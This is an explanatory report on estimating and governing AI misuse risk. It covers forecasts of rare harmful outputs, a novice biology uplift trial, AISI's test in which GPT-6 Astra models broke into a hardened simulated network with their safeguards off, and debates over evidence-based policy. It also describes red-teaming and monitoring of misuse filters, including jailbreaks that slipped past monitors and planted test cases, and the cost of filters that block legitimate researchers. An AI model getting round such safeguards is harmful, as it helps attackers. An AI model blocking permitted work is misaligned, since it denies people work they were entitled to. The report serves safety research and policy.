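The first two probabilities are 10^−6 and 10^−4. Each further tenfold increase in requests shrinks the exponent by another third, to about −2.7 and then −1.8.

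The developer can also add up the risk from all the requests instead of looking only at the worst. If users send 100,000 requests like these, the line implies a 12% chance that the model gives at least one harmful answer. With a million requests, the chance is about 73%. Yet if the developer had tried each of its 1,000 test requests once, it would almost certainly have seen only safe answers.

### How accurate the forecasts were

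Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals and biological agents. A version of Claude that readily complied with such instructions wrote 100,000 requests for each topic. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them as the test, forecast the risk for much larger numbers, and checked the forecasts against the remaining requests. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because they could calculate this without generating thousands of answers.

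They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores, including those of the many harmless-looking requests. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Error using the highest ten scores | Error using a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a chosen danger level | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
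| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecasts were usually much closer than their average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, they came within a factor of ten 86% of the time, so a minority of much larger misses must have raised the average. Many of the probabilities were also so small that a large miss made no practical difference.

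The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The longest forecasts covered up to 500,000 requests. Nobody has checked the method against the billions of requests that a popular model receives, where the developer would have to trust the line much further beyond its data.

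A model can express the same dangerous information in many ways, so the probability that it produces one particular sentence understates the risk. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers generated at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and checked which answers contained a key term. They forecast the highest probability that any single request would produce the term. Their forecasts were off by 0.17 on average, and they correctly predicted whether this probability would exceed 0.5 in 75% of cases.

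Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could keep using the method after release. If the highest elicitation probability among users' requests is rising towards a dangerous level, a developer can estimate how long the model will remain safe to run and fix the problem before the first harmful answer.

### Requests that were missing from the test

All these forecasts assume that the test requests resemble those people will send later. In the experiments this was true by design, because the researchers drew both sets from the same pool. The users were also imaginary and never changed their approach after a refusal. The researchers acknowledge that real attackers do change their approach.

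Suppose one request in 10,000 uses a new trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of containing no examples of it, so the ten highest scores would probably not reflect it. Among 100,000 requests after release, about ten would use the trick and about five would succeed, although the developer in the earlier example had forecast only a 12% chance of at least one harmful answer.

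*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* analyzes the method's errors mathematically and reaches a similar conclusion. The forecasts usually predict too many failures, but they can predict too few when the test has missed a rare type of request that often makes the model fail.

Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could build representative tests from past use. If a developer draws its test from requests it has recognised as misuse, the forecast will have the same gaps as the developer's record of misuse. A random sample of all requests avoids that bias but still contains only what people have tried.

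### Cheaper estimates of rare answers

Measuring an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 by asking the same question repeatedly takes tens of thousands of answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a method that needs fewer, based on importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating the chance of rare events. The researchers create an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and sample from it. To correct for the exaggeration, they weight each harmful answer by the probability that the real model would give it, divided by the probability that the unsafe one would.

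For example, suppose the real model answers a question harmfully once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version does so once in ten. Of 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful. If each has a weight of 0.001, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. With 500 answers from the real model, the researchers would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer. In tests on misuse and on unwanted behaviour by models, this approach needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the results of ordinary sampling.

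The forum post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* reports an even larger saving on Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, by blending the model with another version and extrapolating. A commenter objected that this can make the risk look far too low. If the second version has learned to insult people with one word, blending makes that word more common but doesn't help estimate how often the original model would use a different insult. Importance sampling has a related weakness, since a small sample will probably miss harmful answers that the unsafe version seldom gives.

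### Novices in a real laboratory

Knowing exactly how often a model gives dangerous answers would not show whether anyone could use them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Forecasters had overestimated the trial's results.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers were off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each sample came from.

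The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three model the core of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants worked with a virus commonly used in gene therapy, not a dangerous one.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

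The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Because few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

Other results suggest AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers combined data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that completion rates were low, so it deserves less weight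 than the planned comparison.

The trial is more informative about large effects. The difference in success rates was −1.4 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from −10 to +7. Righetti's threshold for laboratory skills, a gain of 10 points, concerned different participants and a different virus, but the trial's result is still evidence that mid-2025 models had not reached that level.

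The study is weaker evidence about later models. The models' mistakes, such as incorrect DNA sequences and unsuitable materials, held some participants back, and a more accurate model would make fewer of them. Other obstacles might last longer. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them. Within the AI group, people who used the models more did not do significantly better in the cell-growing task.

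The result also does not apply to experts. A trained biologist can ask more precise questions and notice a wrong answer that a novice may waste a week on. The scientists in Anthropic's published biology cases were specialists, so a trial of novices does not measure how much Claude helped them. But an expert may have less to gain, because they already have the laboratory skills that novices lack.

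The trial also left out parts of a real attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or avoid attention, all of which would make success harder. But they couldn't study outside their sessions or ask anyone for help, both of which a determined attacker could do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### A network with no planted way in

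A cyberattack needs no manual skill, so researchers can test a model by letting it carry out a whole attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security company SpecterOps and a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find.

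AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. If the true success rate under these conditions were below 78%, the chance of twelve successes in a row would be less than 5%.

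The models were given the goal of taking control of the research systems, but no instructions on how to do it. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems were monitoring for intruders and responding to them. One security feature was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest fixes. AISI had intended the models to break into the outer systems before reaching the protected ones, but a mistake in the network's setup let them skip that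 step.

In some ways, the test was harder than an attack on a real company. Real companies have employees who make mistakes and old systems that nobody has secured properly, while Zero Energy had neither. AISI also thought that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results. The test shows that GPT-6.2 Astra can find its own way through a network whose designers had tried to leave no way in, but because of these differences it doesn't measure the model's chance of breaking into a particular company.

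### Lessons that expire with the next model

Suppose a developer had detected and recorded every misuse of GPT-5.6 Sol by hackers. It might reasonably have concluded that the model could not get into a well-defended network without a skilled person directing it. That would have been true of GPT-5.6 Sol but not of GPT-6 Astra. Better detection would not have helped, because the records would have covered only people using the weaker model.

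The difference between the models was less abrupt than AISI's result suggests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a separate comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that involved finding new flaws in real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

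When an attack has many steps, steady improvement on each step can cause a sudden jump in how often the whole attack succeeds. A model that completes each step of a 20-step break-in 80% of the time will succeed in about 1% of attempts, while one that completes each step 98% of the time will succeed in about 67%. A developer that looks only at completed attacks will see almost none from the first model and a great many from the second. Measuring the individual steps as well would give it a better chance of anticipating the jump.

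Actual attacks seem to have lagged behind what models could do. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been fixing flaws at a record rate since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By late November the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but it said the attacks exploited no new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). AISI published its results a week later.

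Someone relying only on the incidents would have advised companies to fix familiar weaknesses. This was good advice, since the NCSC thought standard security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. But the attackers commonly used cheap open models or bought access from illegal resellers, so their methods were poor evidence of what someone could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which the NCSC published after AISI's test, says that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

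The same problem affects experiments that find no danger. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's complete failure would have looked reassuring but been a poor guide to the next model. Hong and colleagues' result could also go out of date, though it may do so more slowly because even a better model can't do the physical lab work. A developer can repeat a computer-based test before each release, as AISI did when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November, but another laboratory trial could take months.

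### From experiments to the risk of an attack

The three studies measure different things, and a worrying result in one doesn't imply a worrying result in another.

| Study | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | How often a model gives a harmful answer | Whether the answer helps anyone, and how attackers change their requests |
| Hong and colleagues | How much models help novices with laboratory work | Experts, later models, and the rest of an attack |
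| AISI | Whether a model can break into a network alone | The developer's safeguards, human defenders, and the choice of target |

A high elicitation probability does not necessarily mean much uplift, and a novice may lack the skill to follow even excellent advice. AISI's result shows what GPT-6.2 Astra can do with its safeguards removed, but not how hard they are to bypass.

To estimate the number of successful attacks, a developer must combine several of these quantities. Suppose 50 people a year try to misuse a model for some kind of attack, 10% of them get the help they want, and 20% of those go on to succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is 50 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one a year. If five people try, it is one every ten years, and if 500 try, it is ten a year. Experiments can help estimate the 10% and the 20%, but not the number of people trying. The two percentages may also be too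 low for the most skilled attackers.

Attackers can choose their targets too, whereas AISI gave its models one network and one goal. A criminal who can get into another company with a forgotten key has no reason to spend 15 hours on a hardened network, but a spy who wants a particular company's research may have no easier way in.

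## How much evidence to require before acting

Even with the record of observed misuse, threat models and experiments, a developer can't be sure how much harm a model will do. It still has to decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards. People who agree about the evidence can disagree about this decision because some want evidence of danger before restricting a model, while others want evidence of safety before releasing it.

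### OpenAI's case for learning from release

In the March 2025 statement that defended iterative deployment, OpenAI said it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a single leap. In that case, developers could prepare only by practicing on weak systems, treating them with more caution than they seemed to need, as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now expects AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, so that developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

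OpenAI wrote that "the best time to act is before risks fully materialize", and that it would look for dangerous behaviour in secure tests even if nobody had seen it in the real world. It described lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive. It also accepted that some future models might be too risky for general release, and said it might offer those only to trusted users.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the statement but objected to its account of GPT-2. He said OpenAI was already practicing iterative deployment when it released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, as Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. He said none of that caution came from expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. He also thought the passage made people with concerns look alarmist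 unless they had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers".

Brundage is right about the staged release, and OpenAI's wording has moved slightly towards his account. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes an early version in which OpenAI "didn't release the model", while the current version reads "initially didn't". The complaint about the burden of proof is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to act before risks materialise. But the statement does not specify how much evidence OpenAI would need to hold a model back, so readers can't tell whether its standard is modest or overwhelming.

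Applying lessons from one model to the next also depends on the models being similar. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and small changes. OpenAI's changes have not always been small, as the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in AISI's hardest test showed. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, but only if developers also use it to work out when to stop.

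The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could cause human extinction, published a more hostile reply, *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. It gives one author's views and is mainly about superintelligence, not misuse. The author points out that continuous progress can still be very fast. OpenAI itself expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s. The author also compares OpenAI's appeals to uncertainty with a 1954 tobacco advertisement that questioned the statistics on lung cancer. The author argues that if a company thinks its product might cause extinction, the company should have to show that the product won't.

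The tobacco comparison is only partly fair. Cigarette companies were disputing a harm that researchers had already measured, whereas nobody has yet measured a catastrophe caused by AI. A demand for proof that a model is safe from misuse also needs a numerical limit on risk. No developer can show that nobody will ever misuse its model, but it can try to show that the risk is below an agreed level.

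### Why observed harm can come too late

The argument for acting before anyone has recorded an incident has three steps, each open to a serious objection: some harms are irreversible, the record cannot reveal them in time, and a developer that waits will therefore act too late.

#### Some harms are irreversible

Nobody can bring back people killed in an attack, and a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, warned that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm, but added that experts disagree about how likely this is.

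The best objection is that restrictions can be hard to reverse too. Bommasani and colleagues themselves observed that early policy choices can shape a technology for a long time. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan fear that controls on AI would permanently expand governments' power over what people may build and publish (*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Knight Institute, 2026). Irreversibility is therefore a reason to prefer measures that can be undone. Delaying a release by three months is easier to reverse than either publishing a model's parameters or creating a permanent licensing system.

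#### The record cannot reveal them in time

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Records of misuse provide evidence even more slowly for the rarest harms, since they may contain no cases until the first disaster.

People can have good evidence of a danger before it hurts anyone. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites early research on the ozone layer, in which scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it. Their prediction gave others a reason to look for it. AISI's tests play a similar role for cyberattacks. The premise that evidence comes only after harm is therefore true of the record of observed misuse but not of evidence in general, and it is strongest for threats that nobody can test safely.

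#### Waiting means acting too late

How much evidence a developer should require before acting depends on how fast the harm grows and how long a safeguard takes to build. Suppose the harm doubles every three months and the safeguard takes a year. A developer that starts work when the harm reaches one unit a month will finish when it has reached 16. To finish by the time the harm reaches one unit, the developer would have to start at a sixteenth of a unit, when it might have hardly any cases to learn from. Mowshowitz similarly argues that people who refuse to respond to exponential growth "too early" will respond too late.

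Waiting for the first few cases of misuse does much less harm if the safeguard is a classifier that takes only days to build and deploy. But if the first case is a mass-casualty attack, even a safeguard built that quickly would come too late to prevent it.

The main objection to acting early is that the developer may build the wrong safeguard, as OpenAI did when it limited the length of GPT-3's answers. Bengio and colleagues warn that policymakers who act too soon can entrench measures that don't work. Even if all three premises are true, they support preparing for a threat more strongly than they support any particular restriction, because they don't identify a useful safeguard.

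### The argument over evidence-based policy

Politicians have had the same dispute. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI, and said the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan, argued in another article that policymakers should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal policy".

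Casper and colleagues replied that this standard favours harms that are easy to observe. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Other harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and unprecedented ones have left no data. Technology companies also pay for much of the research. Casper and colleagues noted that five of the seventeen researchers had ties to companies that they did not list in their article. This is a good reason to check the researchers' argument carefully, but it does not refute it.

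Casper and colleagues would require different amounts of evidence for different rules. Substantive regulation, in their terms, limits what developers can do with AI, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by making them document their tests. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to require documentation, which will provide better evidence. Their paper lists 15 goals of this kind, including registering advanced models, assessing their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

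Critics could say that so many requirements would burden developers and lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading companies have already promised to meet some of the most demanding requirements. They add that if stricter rules followed, it would be because the new information had persuaded policymakers. The first answer is less convincing for small developers, which have made no such promises and have fewer staff to do the paperwork.

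The two sides have since turned out to agree on a lot. Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report, which treats predictions, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harm, and supports a system for reporting harmful incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose most restrictions on AI, also favour policies that produce evidence. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises points of agreement among researchers, called for more reporting by the companies that build the most advanced models.

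Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting on limited evidence can produce useless or harmful policies, while waiting for stronger evidence can leave society exposed. They make no policy recommendations. Better incident reporting will ease the dilemma only slowly for well-hidden misuse, because a developer can't report what it hasn't detected.

### A threshold for acting

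One way to decide is to compare the cost of a safeguard with the harm it would prevent. Let p be the probability of the harm without the safeguard, L the loss the safeguard would avoid if the harm were coming, and C the cost of the safeguard. A developer should act if

p × L > C, or p > C/L

If a safeguard costs $100 million and would avoid a loss of $100 billion, it is worth its cost once the probability of that loss exceeds 0.1%. The developer should act even if it is 99.8% sure that nothing will happen, because the remaining 0.2% is twice that threshold.

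L includes only the losses the safeguard would prevent. If attackers could get around it nine times out of ten, it would prevent $10 billion of a $100 billion loss, and the threshold would rise to 1%. A cheap measure doesn't always need less evidence. A reporting rule that costs $1 million and would prevent $1 billion in losses has the same 0.1% threshold as the expensive safeguard.

#### Counting the cost of needless restrictions

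The cost of a safeguard includes the harm it does to legitimate users. Suppose the developer spends $20 million on a filter for biology questions, and the filter also stops 10,000 honest researchers from doing work worth $8,000 each. The lost research adds $80 million, bringing the total cost to $100 million. If one of those projects would have led to a treatment worth another $900 million, the total cost would be $1 billion and the threshold would be 1%.

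A developer that ignored the researchers would count only its own $20 million and act at a probability of 0.02%, which is five times too low. But Bengio and colleagues point out that many of AI's harms fall on third parties, so companies may have too little incentive to prevent them. If the developer would bear only 1% of the $100 billion loss and ignored the rest, it would not act until the probability reached 2%, which is 20 times too high.

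Blocked work is easy to overlook because it leaves little evidence. A developer can count the questions it refuses but can't see the discoveries that answers would have led to, and some researchers will stop asking. Restrictions can even block work on safety. Bengio and colleagues note that cutting off users who seem malicious can hinder researchers testing the models for weaknesses.

Kapoor and Narayanan give encryption as a historical example. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and proposed guaranteed access to private messages because it feared that criminals would communicate in secret. Courts and officials later removed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Officials who weighed the benefits to existing users against the danger from criminals would have missed most of encryption's value.

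#### Where the rule fails

The calculation needs a probability, and often nobody has a reliable one. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say a probability can come from similar past events, a tested model of how the event happens, or someone's judgement. They argue that only judgement is available for human extinction caused by AI, and that judgements vary enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. If credible estimates of a threat run from 0.01% to 1%, a threshold of 0.1% gives no clear answer about whether to act.

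Checking forecasters' past accuracy would not help much. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability of an event and another who does the same but never reports less than 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be confident that the first was better. Yet if the threshold for acting were a probability of 0.1%, the second forecaster's estimates would lead to action on every conceivable threat.

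Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of guesses about the probability of an AI disaster, and that anyone who wants restrictions must justify the numbers behind them. Aryeh Englander, who commented on their essay at AI Snake Oil, objected that when the risk is unknown, policies should also work reasonably well if it turns out to be high. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stating probabilities lets people see who predicts well. This is a good reason to forecast AI's progress on specific tests, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support, but a weaker reason to forecast disasters that may never happen.

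Their criticism applies less strongly to a developer deciding how to protect its own model. They mainly criticize estimates of extinction risk, and they accept that forecasts may help companies. For misuse, experiments can also measure some of the quantities in the calculation, though not how many people will try an attack.

The rule also assumes that the choice is between acting now and never acting, but sometimes it is better to find out more first. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Astronomers had time to take more measurements, which resolved the uncertainty.

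Suppose there is a 0.2% chance that a threat is real, and that if it is, it will do $100 billion of avoidable harm at an unpredictable time in the next year. The expected loss is $200 million, so an expected-loss rule supports spending $100 million on a safeguard now. But if a $1 million test could show within a month whether the threat is real, waiting for the result would cost only about $18 million on average, mostly from the risk of harm during that month. If the test took the whole year, waiting would cost about $200 million.

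If the potential loss has no limit, the rule can justify any restriction, however harmful. It also adds everyone's gains and losses together, so it can approve a restriction that ruins a few people's work to give many others a little more safety. The rule does not address the moral question of whether this is fair.

### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to rely less on predicting particular disasters and more on being able to withstand them. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they adopt a definition of resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm. They favour measures that are useful however AI develops, such as early warning systems and better defences for software. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for instance, makes it harder to build a biological weapon whether or not the attacker uses AI.

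Resilience avoids some of the hardest questions about evidence. A hospital that secures its computers benefits even if no AI-run attack comes, because it is also safer from ordinary criminals. Its defenses also help whichever model an attacker uses, while restricting one company's model does nothing about an open-weight alternative. Kapoor and Narayanan think the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones, so restricting the closed ones can't gain much more time than that.

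Kapoor and Narayanan support this with the history of cybersecurity. For years, automated tools have been far better than people at finding some software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders used them to fix the flaws. But the tools did not choose a route into a company and carry out the whole attack, as GPT-6 Astra later did in AISI's test. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a while teenagers could bring down major websites. They accept that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run.

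Resilience is hard to put into practice because so many people have to act. A government can restrict a handful of AI companies with one order, but protecting hospitals, schools and power grids takes money, new laws and cooperation between agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan think the US government is bad at this sort of work and describe its efforts so far as underwhelming.

The threshold rule can justify an expensive restriction even when resilience would be better value. Suppose an avoidable loss of $100 billion has a 0.2% chance of happening each year. A restriction that would prevent it costs $100 million a year and saves an expected $200 million, so it meets the threshold. But if better defences cost $20 million a year and would prevent 90% of the loss, they save an expected $180 million, for a net gain of $160 million rather than $100 million. Once they are in place, the restriction would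 save only the remaining $20 million a year, less than it costs. If the government needs two years to build the defences, though, the restriction is worth having until they are ready.

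## Combining the record with anticipation

To compare the cost of a safeguard with the harm it would prevent, a developer needs to estimate how often the harm will happen. Threat modellers can make an estimate before anyone has recorded a case, and the developer can correct it as cases arrive. Bayes's theorem shows how large the correction should be.

### Updating a yearly rate

When a kind of misuse happens at an unknown average rate, the developer can describe its beliefs about that rate with a gamma distribution, a curve over the positive numbers with a shape *a* and an exposure *b*. The threat modellers' opinion then counts for as much as having seen *a* events in *b* years, so their average estimate is *a*/*b* events per year.

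The developer then records n cases in T years. If it detects each case with probability d, its record is worth only dT years of perfect observation. Its updated average estimate is

(a + n) / (b + dT)

The table applies this formula to two invented examples.

| | Catastrophe | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modellers' estimate (a/b) | 1/50 = 0.020 a year | 1/0.01 = 100 a year |
| Cases recorded (n) | 0 | 400 |
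| Years of records (T) | 4 | 1 |
| Detection probability (d) | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Updated estimate | 0.0196 a year | 978 a year |
| Weight of the record | 2% | 98% |

The last row comes from writing the updated estimate as a weighted average of the threat modellers' figure, a/b, and the rate estimated from the record alone, n/(dT). The record's weight is dT/(b + dT).

The threat modellers underestimated the rate of fraud by a factor of about ten, and a single year of cases almost corrected their estimate. If they had underestimated the catastrophe's rate by the same factor, so that its true rate was 0.2 a year, there would still be an 82% chance of seeing no catastrophe in the four-year record. The estimate for common misuse therefore depends on the record, while the estimate for rare misuse stays close to the threat modellers' initial one.

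One recorded catastrophe would double the catastrophe estimate to 0.039 a year, while one more fraud would raise the fraud estimate by only two or three. The size of the catastrophe increase depends on how confident the threat modellers were. If they had chosen a = 10 and b = 500, their average would still be 0.020, but a recorded catastrophe would raise it only to 0.022. Forecasters have made large errors about AI and biological risk, so they should be slow to claim that much confidence.

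### When uncertainty about d matters

The developer rarely knows d, but this barely affects the updated estimate for the catastrophe, which is 0.020 if the developer detects nothing and 0.0185 if it detects everything. It matters much more for fraud, where the same 400 cases imply about 1,900 frauds a year if d is 0.2 and about 660 if d is 0.6. Collecting more cases doesn't help, because a high rate with poor detection produces the same count as a low rate with good detection.

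Uncertainty about d can matter even when the record is empty, if the misuse is more common than a catastrophe. Suppose threat modellers expect five severe operations a year, with a = 1 and b = 0.2, and the developer records none in four years. The estimate falls to about 0.6 a year if d is 0.4, but only to about 3.6 if d is 0.02.

Suppose a developer starts out thinking these two values of d are equally likely. The empty record is evidence of poor detection, because it would be much more surprising if d were 0.4. The developer should therefore raise its probability that d is 0.02 to about 87%, which gives an estimate of about 3.2 operations a year, rather than the midpoint of about 2.1. To improve on this estimate, it has to measure d.

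### Planting test cases

A developer can measure d by planting synthetic cases. Staff or contractors act out misuse through ordinary accounts without telling the reviewers, and the developer counts how many of these operations end up in the record. Because the developer knows how many it planted, it doesn't have to infer the total from overlapping lists, as researchers do in capture-recapture.

If the developer plants 50 frauds and catches 20, its estimate of d is 0.4, with a 95% interval of about 0.28 to 0.54. With 400 real cases caught, that implies between about 730 and 1,400 frauds a year. For severe misuse, detection may be so poor that the developer learns little from 50 planted cases. If it catches none of them, the rule of three shows only that d is probably below 0.06.

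Planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones. Staff are likely to base them on past cases, which the classifier may also have learned from. Staff also have no money or freedom at stake, so they may be less careful than a criminal, and their new accounts with no other activity may look odd to a reviewer. Suppose the developer catches 80% of planted frauds but only 40% of real ones. It would estimate 500 real frauds from the 400 it caught, when there were 1,000. Planted scams can also be harder to catch, because they have no victims to complain about them, and the developer would then overestimate the total.

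Planting also can't measure the whole of d. Every planted case uses the developer's own model, so the test can't account for attackers who use a model that nobody monitors. In the earlier example of filters, a severe operation had a 5% chance of reaching the record if it used a monitored model, but only a 2% chance overall. Even a perfect planting exercise would measure the 5%, not the 2%.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an automated filter for dangerous biology, in which a fast classifier picks out anything about biology and a slower monitor judges whether it is dangerous. In tests, the classifier recognised 96% of biology content. The monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content in a difficult set labelled by biology experts, which included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. Reusing past misses makes a test harder, but it can't add tricks that nobody has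 noticed.

About 35% of what the slower monitor flagged in this test was not dangerous. In ordinary use that share would probably be much higher, because dangerous requests are far rarer there than in a test set. OpenAI chose to catch more dangerous content even though this sometimes blocks safe uses.

Developers can make such tests more realistic by choosing the right testers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends keeping the people who attack safeguards separate from those who build them, so that the two groups don't share blind spots. It also recommends giving the attackers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real criminal may put in far more effort than the testers.

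Real conversations can provide a further check. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company re-examines stored conversations using systems that are too slow or expensive to run while a customer waits. This lets it estimate how often its faster classifiers miss attacks and how often they block harmless requests. The method avoids the artificiality of planted cases, but it can find only the attacks that the slower systems detect.

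### A safety case for misuse

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose model could help amateurs cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer has to show that its safeguards keep the added risk below a chosen threshold.

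#### The uplift model

Experts first estimate how many amateurs attempt the harm each year, how long each is willing to spend on it, and how much damage a success would do. They also estimate how likely an attempt made without AI is to succeed after a given amount of time. The developer then tests its model to find out how much an unprotected version would raise that chance.

The safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. Suppose an attacker needs r answers and could get Q of them a week from an unprotected model, but has to spend E(r) weeks getting around the safeguards. If p(t) is the chance of success after t weeks, then

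p with safeguards (r/Q + E(r)) = p without safeguards (r/Q)

To take an example with invented figures, if an attacker who does 12 weeks of work with an unprotected model would need 28 more weeks to get past the safeguards on a protected one, then 40 weeks with the protected model gives the same chance of success as 12 weeks with the unprotected model.

| Time the attacker will spend | Attempts a year | Success without AI | Success with unprotected AI | Success with protected AI |
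|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 5 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
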